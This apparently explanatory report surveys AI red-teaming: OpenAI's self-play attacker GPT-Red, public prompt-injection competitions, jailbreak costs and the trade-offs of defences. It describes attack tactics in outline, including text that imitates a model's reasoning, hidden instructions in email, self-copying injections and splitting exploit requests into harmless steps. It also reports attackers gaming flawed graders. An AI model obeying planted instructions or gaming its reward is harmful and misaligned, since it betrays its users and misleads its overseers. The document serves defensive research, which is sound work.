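In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues described GPT-Red, an OpenAI model that learned through self-play to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. Its training was far larger than in the smaller studies, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a commercial GPT-5 model. In the published tests, later attackers beat old and new defenders more often than earlier attackers did, and the commercial models that OpenAI then trained on GPT-Red's attacks resist nearly all of them. It is less clear how those models would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat them.

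### How GPT-Red and its defenders train

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It trained against a varied group of OpenAI models, which learned at the same time. The team adapted the contests from ordinary tasks in its commercial training, such as searching the web, answering email and editing code. GPT-Red can change one thing the defender is about to read, such as a web page or a few unimportant files, but it can't change the user's instructions. These limits roughly match what a real outsider could control.

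Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The training system picks a task, a defender, a place to plant the attack and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red receives limited information, usually the user's latest message and the original content that it may change.
3. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the attack.
4. It submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
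5. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
6. The system plants the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
7. Both sides receive rewards, and reinforcement learning updates them.

The third step makes the attacker much more efficient. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested an attacker that was not being trained and gave it a fixed number of tries per case. It succeeded in more cases when it could revise one attack repeatedly than when it made the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red also writes programs that test many variants at once. In one task, it worked out a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities with repeated queries.

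The rewards depend on the type of attack. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is rewarded for reaching its goal, and the defender for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the user's task. Both can lose, as when the defender spots the attack but abandons the task. In a direct injection, a program checks whether the defender followed a developer's rule, and one side's gain is often the other's loss. For jailbreaks, a grading scheme measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible.

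Without the validity checks, GPT-Red could earn reward by breaking the rules, for example by rewriting parts of a page that no outsider could edit. Some checks use ordinary code to test an attack's format or length, and others use language models. In jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject requests that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation of it.

Attackers still found loopholes in the grading. In one direct-injection task, the developer's rule banned emojis and unusual symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick, so some of the attackers' measured success on these tasks came from faults in the grader.

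### Dips, recoveries and a time-shift test

The best evidence on how the contest develops comes from controlled experiments separate from GPT-Red's main training. In these, the attacker started as an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without refusing requests, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models. All the tasks were direct injections.

The attack success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered. According to Wallace and colleagues, each dip came when the defender learned to resist the current strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. Simple attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early. Later, attackers learned to write text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats a planted instruction as a decision it has already made.

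Dips and recoveries are consistent with both cycling and escalation, as the two-attack game shows. The late appearance of more complex attacks suggests escalation, but a time-shift test is a better way to distinguish between them.

Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later saved versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. If the attackers had been cycling, they would have become worse against the early defenders, so they escalated, at least over the period tested.

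The changing defenders probably caused much of this gain. Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn became good at beating that defender but did worse against others, though Wallace and colleagues mention this result without publishing the data. Phage that evolved against unchanging bacteria had a similar weakness.

The time-shift test is weaker evidence about the defenders, because Wallace and colleagues draw conclusions from the grid only about attackers. They tested defenders on a separate set of direct injections kept out of training. Average resistance to these rose fairly steadily during self-play, but some forgetting could have gone unnoticed, because an average can rise while resistance to one kind of attack falls.

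That separate test also compared self-play with training against fixed attackers, which did not learn. Defenders trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust, even when the fixed attackers could test and revise their attacks. The smaller studies had given mixed results on whether self-play was better.

The grid also covers only one kind of task, in which a developer's rule conflicts with a later message, and the pattern may differ for agents that read email or browse the web. All the attackers and defenders in the grid come from the experiment itself, so a new attacker might still beat the final defender, as in Go.

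### Why the attacker needs many defenders

In preliminary runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The reward encourages this. Suppose attack A works on the defender 60% of the time and attack B 50%. The attacker gets the most reward by always using A, so training gradually eliminates B, even though B works nearly as often.

Suppose there is now a second defender, and A works only on the first and B only on the second. If the attacker meets each equally often, it succeeds 30% of the time by always using A and 25% by always using B. If it first tests which defender it is facing and chooses the right attack, it succeeds 55% of the time. Training now favours keeping both attacks and learning when to use each.

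A single defender that keeps learning, as in Self-RedTeam, can also force the attacker to vary its attacks, because the defender eventually learns to resist A. But the attacker has a reason to change only after its current attack starts to fail. A group of defenders with different weaknesses rewards variety from the start, much as training against a mixture of opponents helped in Colonel Blotto.

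Wallace and colleagues checked for this variety by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, which did not learn during the run. They then tried each attack that had worked on one defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to probe each model and tailor its attack.

Differences in strength among the defenders could explain some of the failures. If the nine defenders differed only in strength, attacks that beat the weakest would often fail against the strongest, even if the attacks weren't tailored to a particular defender. Tailoring is the better explanation where attacks found on model X fail on model Y and attacks found on Y fail on X. The experiment shows that the attacker can keep a varied set of attacks, but because the defenders were frozen, it doesn't show how a contest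 with nine learning defenders would develop.

General strength also matters. When the team replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against other GPT models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Results between OpenAI's models therefore seem to depend on both general strength and specialisation against particular opponents.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists

By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues compared it with people by re-running scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Much of its advantage came from testing its attacks. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and far better when it could first test attacks on the defender. People may still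 think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't generate.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. In a test of data theft from a coding agent, GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder tasks after GPT-5.5 had stalled.

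OpenAI then stopped training GPT-Red and used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. This was no longer self-play, because only the defender, GPT-5.6, was still learning. Because it adapted last, its results should look good.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share resisted | How they differ from its training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 99.95% | Same attacker |
| Imitations of the model's own reasoning | 95.9% | Collected from an attacker that specialised in them |
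| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Over 96% | Same attacker, new scenarios |
| Attacks by people in the competition | 100% | Written by people, for earlier models |
| Attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of training | Just over 50% to 89% | Stronger attacks or unfamiliar tasks |

The improvement on imitated reasoning is the largest, because GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. Outside researchers independently discovered the same kind of attack, so the weakness mattered beyond OpenAI's own tests. But GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-5.6 is several versions newer than GPT-5.1 and differs in many other ways. OpenAI had also been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since about GPT-5.2.

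The attacks and tasks kept out of training are a harder test of general resistance. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept out of training one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all tasks involving coding agents. Resistance to these attacks rose during training, so GPT-5.6 learned something more general than how to recognise the attacks it had seen. The Go defender had not learned anything this general about rings.

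Nearly half of the attacks in the hardest of these sets still worked. OpenAI chose strong attacks, so ordinary ones would succeed less often. Mistakes in labelling or scoring may also keep any model from a perfect result.

Indirect injections are also harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, on average, 3.77% of indirect attempts and about 0.05% of direct attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model. If ten indirect attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 32% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an attack that fails once may keep failing on the same task, but an attacker who keeps trying still has a better than 3.77% chance of succeeding at least once.

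OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability in GPT-5.6 from this training, and OpenAI's tests for needless refusals did not suggest that the model was resisting attacks simply by refusing more. If that holds more widely, making a defence general has so far done little harm to a model's usefulness.

GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 also improved less at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI reports in GPT-5.6's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, that Sol resisted jailbreaks spread over several turns about as well as GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI was still revising this test and regards the result as only a rough guide. On a test of resistance to injections in web searches and software functions, by contrast, the score rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.91 for Sol. The gains seem to be concentrated on the kinds of attack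 GPT-Red had trained on most, and a real attacker could switch to a kind it had trained on less.

Most of these results come from OpenAI's own tests with its attacker, GPT-Red. The company sensibly keeps the model private so that criminals can't use it, but this also prevents outside researchers from repeating the experiments.

### GPT-6 Astra and attacks that copy themselves

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for a later model, released in September, for which OpenAI scaled up the GPT-Red approach. Resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 to 99.79%, and resistance to direct ones reached 99.99%. OpenAI used the GPT-Red tests it had introduced for GPT-5.6, so the results show that Astra does better on those tests, but not how it would do against a stronger attacker.

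Gray Swan, an outside company that tests the security of AI models, compared GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra using 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra.

In OpenAI's indirect test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. In Gray Swan's, it fell by a factor of about three. OpenAI's figures are for single attempts, while Gray Swan's are for sets of 15. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold improvement.

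One would expect this gap if part of Astra's resistance were specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. The gap doesn't prove this, because the tests also used different tasks, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on. Gray Swan also used a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who could adapt to Astra might do better.

The jailbreak results are more encouraging about general resistance. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training and describes them as quite different from those it had. But they came from OpenAI's internal testing, so people with other ideas might find weaknesses they missed.

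In September, OpenAI also disclosed a new kind of attack, which it had seen only in simulations. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes injections that spread like a computer worm. An agent reads an infected email or file and copies the injection into its own emails and files, where other agents may read it.

According to CBINews (2026), in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身*, OpenAI found self-copying attacks in June after adding a goal to GPT-Red's training, which was to make the target model repeat the injection in outgoing messages or other open channels. GPT-Red therefore did not come up with the idea of self-copying by itself. The published examples worked on GPT-5.5 and a model based on GPT-5.4 mini, so they don't show that GPT-5.6 or Astra has the same weakness. OpenAI plans to include self-copying among the attacker's goals when it trains future models.

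Low attack success on the existing goals may therefore be weak evidence of low success on goals that nobody has added yet. GPT-Red can invent new ways of reaching a goal, but people chose the goals in its training, and in this case a person's idea gave both sides a new area to learn.

### The flywheel claim

Wallace and colleagues predict escalation. They believe they have found a self-sustaining "flywheel" for safety, in which each more robust model should give the next attacker more to learn from, and each stronger attacker should help make the next model more robust.

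The results so far partly support the claim that the process sustains itself. Over about six months, OpenAI trained stronger and stronger attackers, and each new GPT model resisted prompt injections better than the last. But OpenAI would also need to show that the robustness of GPT-5.6 or Astra makes the next attacker stronger.

It might do the opposite, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. If GPT-Red learned from groups of eight independent attempts, as in the AdvGRPO example, and each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, about 98% of the groups would contain no success. OpenAI can reduce this problem by letting GPT-Red revise an attack many times before submitting it, and by training it against weaker defenders alongside the strongest ones.

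OpenAI also keeps adding resources from outside the contest. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, already a capable model, and its predecessors used increasing amounts of computing power. Researchers also supplied new tasks and goals. These additions could keep both sides improving even if the contest alone would stall, so it is unclear from the results how much of the progress is self-sustaining.

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They hope that the flywheel will let OpenAI keep pace with more capable models and adversaries. Even if it does, both sides could grow much stronger while attacks succeed about as often as before. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Attack success rates have fallen a long way since then, but Gray Swan's 8.5% shows that some known attacks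 still get through to Astra.

A direct test of the flywheel would be to freeze Astra and train a new attacker against it, starting from a model at least as capable as Astra. If the new attacker found many successful attacks using a small fraction of the compute spent on Astra's robustness training, Astra's near-perfect scores would resemble the Go defender's record against old attackers. If it found few even with a large amount of compute, the defence would be much stronger than the present tests can show, but the next attacker would also have few successful attacks to learn from.

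## Deployed models: what happens when new attackers arrive

Once a company releases a model, anyone can attack it, including people with ideas that nobody at the company has had. Attackers also have incentives, such as money, reputation or an answer the model refuses to give. The products change too. A chatbot that gains access to its user's email gives attackers a new way to attack it, even if the underlying model stays the same.

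Evidence from deployed models is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments. Developers often change the model, the filters around it and the product at once, so outsiders can't tell which change stopped an attack. Researchers can replay an old attack on a newer model, but the person who wrote it might have found a different attack for that model. Companies also replace their tests often, sometimes because new models get almost perfect scores. As a result, nobody can fill in a complete time-shift grid for commercial models. The evidence comes mainly from new attackers facing current models and from old attacks replayed against newer ones.

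### Public competitions

Gray Swan has run two large competitions in which members of the public attacked AI agents for prize money. The agents did simulated work, such as shopping or handling medical records, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

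| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The two competitions had different rules, so their almost equal overall success rates don't show that models had stopped improving. The first competition allowed both direct attacks by the user and text planted in material the agent would read. The second allowed only planted text, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The attacker uses text hidden in a marketing email to tell the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

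In the first competition, participants broke all 22 models on every kind of behaviour they targeted. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one try, the attacks broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten tries they broke nearly all of them for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

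Success rates in the second competition ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These rates probably overstate how often a single real attempt would succeed, because participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause. But real agents may read thousands of outside messages a day, so even a 0.5% success rate could mean frequent failures.

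For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The models did not change during the competition, so the result shows only that attackers were not running out of attacks after a few weeks, not what would have happened if developers had patched the models as attacks came in.

### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against the competition's models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. In the first competition, too, attacks that beat strong models usually beat weak ones.

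This looks more like a ranking by overall robustness than a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If models differed mainly in which attacks they resisted, attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 should also have often failed on Qwen3 VL. The ranking may be less pronounced than it looks, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to others. The comparison also covers models that were available at about the same time, so it can't show whether later attackers were stronger than earlier ones.

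Some tactics lasted from one competition to the next. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning was a common tactic in the first and had the highest success rate of any tactic in the second, at 4.3% of attempts. GPT-Red also learned this tactic. Another template in the second competition told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. It worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with minor changes of wording. Attackers evidently did not need a new idea for each model, as they would have if developers had blocked every known tactic.

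General ability alone does not determine how well a model resists attack. In the second competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between ability and attack success was weak and not statistically significant.

### Success rates across model releases

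The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that prompt-injection success rates had declined over time. To measure the decline, researchers would need to run the same test on many successive models, but the longest available record combines several tests whose results are not comparable with one another.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an early Gray Swan test of a model released in late 2025. VentureBeat reports a different test of its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra use a newer Gray Swan test for models released between June and September 2026. The table gives the chance that at least one attack attempt succeeds.

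| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Gray Swan test | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% (100 attempts) |
| Graphical computer use, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | – | 78.6% (200 attempts) |
| 2026 Gray Swan test | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% (15 attempts) |
| 2026 Gray Swan test | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15 attempts) |
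| 2026 Gray Swan test | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15 attempts) |
| 2026 Gray Swan test | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% (15 attempts) |
| 2026 Gray Swan test | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% (15 attempts) |
| 2026 Gray Swan test | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% (15 attempts) |

The attack success rate at ten attempts fell from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 to 4.9% for Fable 5, but this is not a reliable measure of progress because the attacks were different. Even for Opus 4.5 alone, the success rate of a single attempt was 4.7% in the early Gray Swan test but only 0.5% in the public competition, where many attempts were weak.

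The results for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, and safeguards reduced this only to 57.1%. Fable 5.1 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. New kinds of product can therefore make models vulnerable again, even after developers have stopped nearly all attacks in other settings.

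The three Claude results in the 2026 test can be compared because all three models ran under the same conditions. Anthropic had changed those conditions since its previous card, adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks. It also switched on filters that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled 23% of the runs for Fable 5.1, but this does not explain the low success rate, which was about the same whichever model answered.

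Comparisons between companies are less certain. The OpenAI and Anthropic cards describe almost the same set of attacks (1,810 and 1,804), but the models had different safeguards. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash has only one result in this series. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of attacks worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. However, participants had attacked only the older of the two during the competition, so some of the attacks were tailored to it.

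For this reason, Anthropic now leaves out models that competitors have targeted. That makes the remaining comparisons fairer, but the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 then measures only how well attacks developed against other models work on it. People attacking Fable 5.1 itself might do better, as new attackers did against the finished defender in Go. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

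OpenAI's own series of scores also has a break. Scores on its test of injections in web searches and software functions rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI retired the test in the Astra card because recent models had nearly reached the maximum. The company warns against comparing scores from different cards because its tests and graders change.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, those figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others, and persistence helped little in the hardest ones.

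### How much work a jailbreak takes

Success rates are a poor measure of jailbreaking by experts, who can keep working until they succeed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instead measures how long the institute's staff need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. By the time of the report, the institute had found one for every system it had tested.

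It compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. The first took ten minutes to break and the second over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The testers used an already public attack on the first model but had to invent one for the second, so part of the difference depends on whether a ready-made attack existed. If someone published the seven-hour attack, the next person could break the second model within minutes, until the company blocked the attack.

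Davies (2025), who works on these tests at the institute, calls time a rough measure in *State of Jailbreaks*. He also reports large differences in how long models took to break at a single point in time. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took 30 minutes and others five hours. Protection was strongest where companies had invested in it, for example by adding separate models to monitor conversations. In data from the first public competition, general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models.

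Later figures measure attacks in money instead of time, so they cannot extend the same series. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would pay to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

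Attackers with better access may need far less time. According to the security company Penligent, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours, when it had extensive information about the system. People who want harmful help can also choose the weakest model that is capable enough, so stronger protection on Fable 5 may only send them to another company's model. Someone planting a prompt injection usually has less choice, because the victim decides which agent to use.

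Before Anthropic released Fable 5.1, outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking its cyber safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, however, they obtained a complete exploit by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a less capable model for the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce similar results on their own. Such attacks are still hard to stop, because refusing every harmless component would also mean refusing a lot of ordinary programming.

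Progress varied by type of attack, even within one company. Fable 5.1 resisted prompt injections much better than Fable 5 did, but the two were about equally robust against an automated attacker seeking help with cyberattacks. That attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model and return to an earlier point in the conversation when an approach failed.

### Two decades of email spam

Email spam has a much longer record. Developers trained filters on examples of spam, and spammers responded with misspellings, irrelevant ordinary words and text inside images. Pu and Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, tracked these tricks in more than a million messages collected over three years. Some almost disappeared, while others remained common even though filters looked for them.

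The overall volume of spam changed more slowly. The security company Kaspersky put spam at about 85% of all email in 2009, 55% in 2015 and 47% in 2024. Filters contributed to the fall, but police and technology companies also shut down several large networks of hijacked computers that sent spam. Most spam no longer reaches its target. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the email in an average Gmail inbox.

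Spammers can survive very high failure rates because sending a message costs almost nothing. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich and colleagues (2008) took control of part of a spam network and counted 28 attempted purchases from almost 350 million messages, or about one in 12 million. An attack on an AI agent that can transfer money might need to succeed only once to be worthwhile.

The contest between spammers and filters most resembles settling into an uneven but stable balance, even as individual tricks come and go. The evidence is incomplete, because the volume and inbox figures compare spammers only with the filters of their own time. The balance also depends on continually updating the filters, because spammers keep learning too.

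### Settling, escalation or spending

Attack and defence among AI models do not yet appear to have settled, because results still change a lot from one release to the next. The time needed for a biological-misuse jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, and the attack success rate at 15 attempts fell from 6.5% to 1.0% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Rising effort does not prove escalation either, since attackers may need longer just because the defence has improved. The best current evidence that attackers have also improved is Davies's account of two years of testing, in which his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. Given the transfer results, those newer attacks would probably also work on older, weaker models. But attackers could also produce more sophisticated attacks by working longer, without becoming more skilled.

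Work on defences is the best-supported explanation for the defenders' gains. Attackers can need hours to break a model on a heavily protected subject but only minutes to break the same model on another. That difference would be hard to explain if models were becoming robust just by becoming more capable. OpenAI credits new training methods for raising refusals on its cyber jailbreak tests from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra.

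More spending is consistent with escalation, since companies improve their defences by paying for research, computing power and monitoring. Most likely, the two sides are escalating and defenders have recently gained ground where they spent most, although the attackers' side is poorly measured. Whether defenders can afford to continue depends on what each side spends, but the published figures cover only the attackers' hours and dollars. They therefore cannot show whether defence is getting cheaper relative to attack.

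Making attacks harder can be worthwhile even if the contest never settles. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay easy, widespread misuse while society prepares for it. The delay is limited because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. Once such a model is downloadable, users can remove its safeguards, and its developer can no longer patch the copies they hold.

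## Whether the conditions that decide the outcome in microbes hold for AI models

In the microbial experiments, bacteria tended to escalate against phage when they met phage often and lost little by resisting them. Researchers have measured rough equivalents of these conditions for AI models, along with the computing power that attackers and defenders need to improve. But unlike bacteria, developers can store every known attack, update millions of copies of a model at once, and redesign an agent so that some attacks have no target.

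### What robustness costs

Resistance can make an AI model refuse or ignore harmless material, fail at more tasks, or need more computation.

The clearest evidence that these costs can fall comes from filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version refused 0.38% of real users' requests and added 23% to the cost of running the model. The newest version flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial and needed 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of filters. An intermediate version had already cut computation to 28%, by running the filters more efficiently and using one that needs little computation to decide which conversations a more demanding one should check. The newest version replaces that first filter with a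 simple detector, which reads the model's internal activity as the model writes and needs almost no extra computation. The detector passes about 5.5% of conversations to the separate, more demanding filter.

The drop in refusals is smaller when measured against the team's own rebuilt version of the older filters, which refused only 0.073%. The gain in robustness is also uncertain. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older filters and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest. Even if the two were equally robust, testers would find one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The fall in computation is much too large to be due to chance.

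Defences against prompt injection vary more in how much they impair a model's ordinary work. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested four of them on open-weight models. All four made the models follow planted instructions less often, but also made them ignore more of the text they were supposed to work on. With one defence, DefensiveTokens, failures to handle text properly rose by up to 42 percentage points. Another, SecAlign, more often got models to treat a planted instruction as ordinary text. One model followed planted instructions at similarly low rates under both defences, so defences that provide similar security can differ greatly in how much they impair a model's work.

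Stopping the last few attacks can cause the largest drop in the harmless tasks an agent completes. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), one pair of defences let 0.4% of attacks succeed while the agent completed 77.5% of harmless tasks. A stack of four defences stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 5.0% of harmless tasks.

Many studies do not report this kind of loss. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that most papers on protecting an agent's memory report attack success and little else. It also cites an older test in which false alarms from an attack detector cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. By contrast, OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability after training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks. Training resistance into a large model may therefore reduce ordinary performance less than adding a detector afterwards, although no study has compared the two on the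 same model and tasks.

Resistance can also fade when training stops rewarding it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of its training. After the model had learned to imitate good answers, well-known jailbreak templates worked on 50% of harmful requests within ten tries. The figure rose to 67% after training on people's preferences, and to 90% after training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Bacteria similarly lose resistance that handicaps them once phage stop threatening them. The cause may be different in Tulu 3, because later training could have damaged its resistance by accident, even if resistance was not a handicap. Either way, a developer that hardens a model early and then trains it for something else has to test it again.

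### How often agents meet attacks

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and checked the matches. It found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had put about 80% of these on their own sites, and many injections in the full dataset aimed to protect content from AI systems or to identify bots, not to harm users. The search would have missed injections with unfamiliar wording.

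Few of these attempts would work. When the researchers had 13 models process such pages, smaller models obeyed at most 8% of the time if they were given plain text. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main text.

An agent that opened 1,000 random web pages a day would come across a prompt injection about once every four months. A million such agents would together come across about 8,000 a day, so the company that runs the model faces attacks constantly even though each user rarely does. Selection in bacteria depends on the risk to each cell, whereas a developer responds to the total number of attacks across all users.

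Samples of random web pages probably understate the risk, since attackers can place injections where agents are likely to look. Microsoft observed many attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants' memory through links that fill in a prompt when clicked. Google found 32% more malicious injections on the public web in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. Most of the attempts Google found were crude, but its scan left out most social media.

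The encounter rate affects how much ordinary performance is worth giving up. In the *DefenseComposer* example, moving from the pair of defences to the stack of four stops another 4 attacks in every 1,000, but loses 725 harmless tasks in every 1,000. If a share e of tasks involves an attack, and one successful attack does as much harm as L failed tasks, the stack is better only when

0.004·e·L > 0.725

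L would have to exceed about 180 if every task involved an attack, and about 180,000 if one task in 1,000 did. Rare attacks therefore favour an imperfect defence with smaller drawbacks, just as resistance benefits bacteria only when phage kill more susceptible cells than would be lost to the drawbacks of resistance.

Developers can stage attacks on their own models, whereas bacteria cannot choose how many phage they meet. OpenAI used GPT-Red to give its models far more practice against strong attacks than real websites would have provided. Developers can make the encounter rate in training as high as they are willing to pay for, so a scarcity of real attacks need not slow the defence.

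### How fast each side finds something new

Phage sometimes stalled because their next improvement needed two mutations at once. In AI, the supply of new attacks and defences depends mainly on ideas and computing power.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how much extra computing power helps each side. The defenders were mostly text classifiers, such as spam filters, with under 8 million to over 11 billion parameters. The main attack added ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a text and adjusted them until the classifier made a mistake. In each round of defence, the researchers created 200 new attacks on the current model, added them to a pool of all the earlier ones, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary texts. Five rounds cut attack success on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and accuracy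 on ordinary texts usually held steady or improved.

The team then asked how much computing power an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against a defender with a given amount of training. The result roughly follows

A = k·D^β

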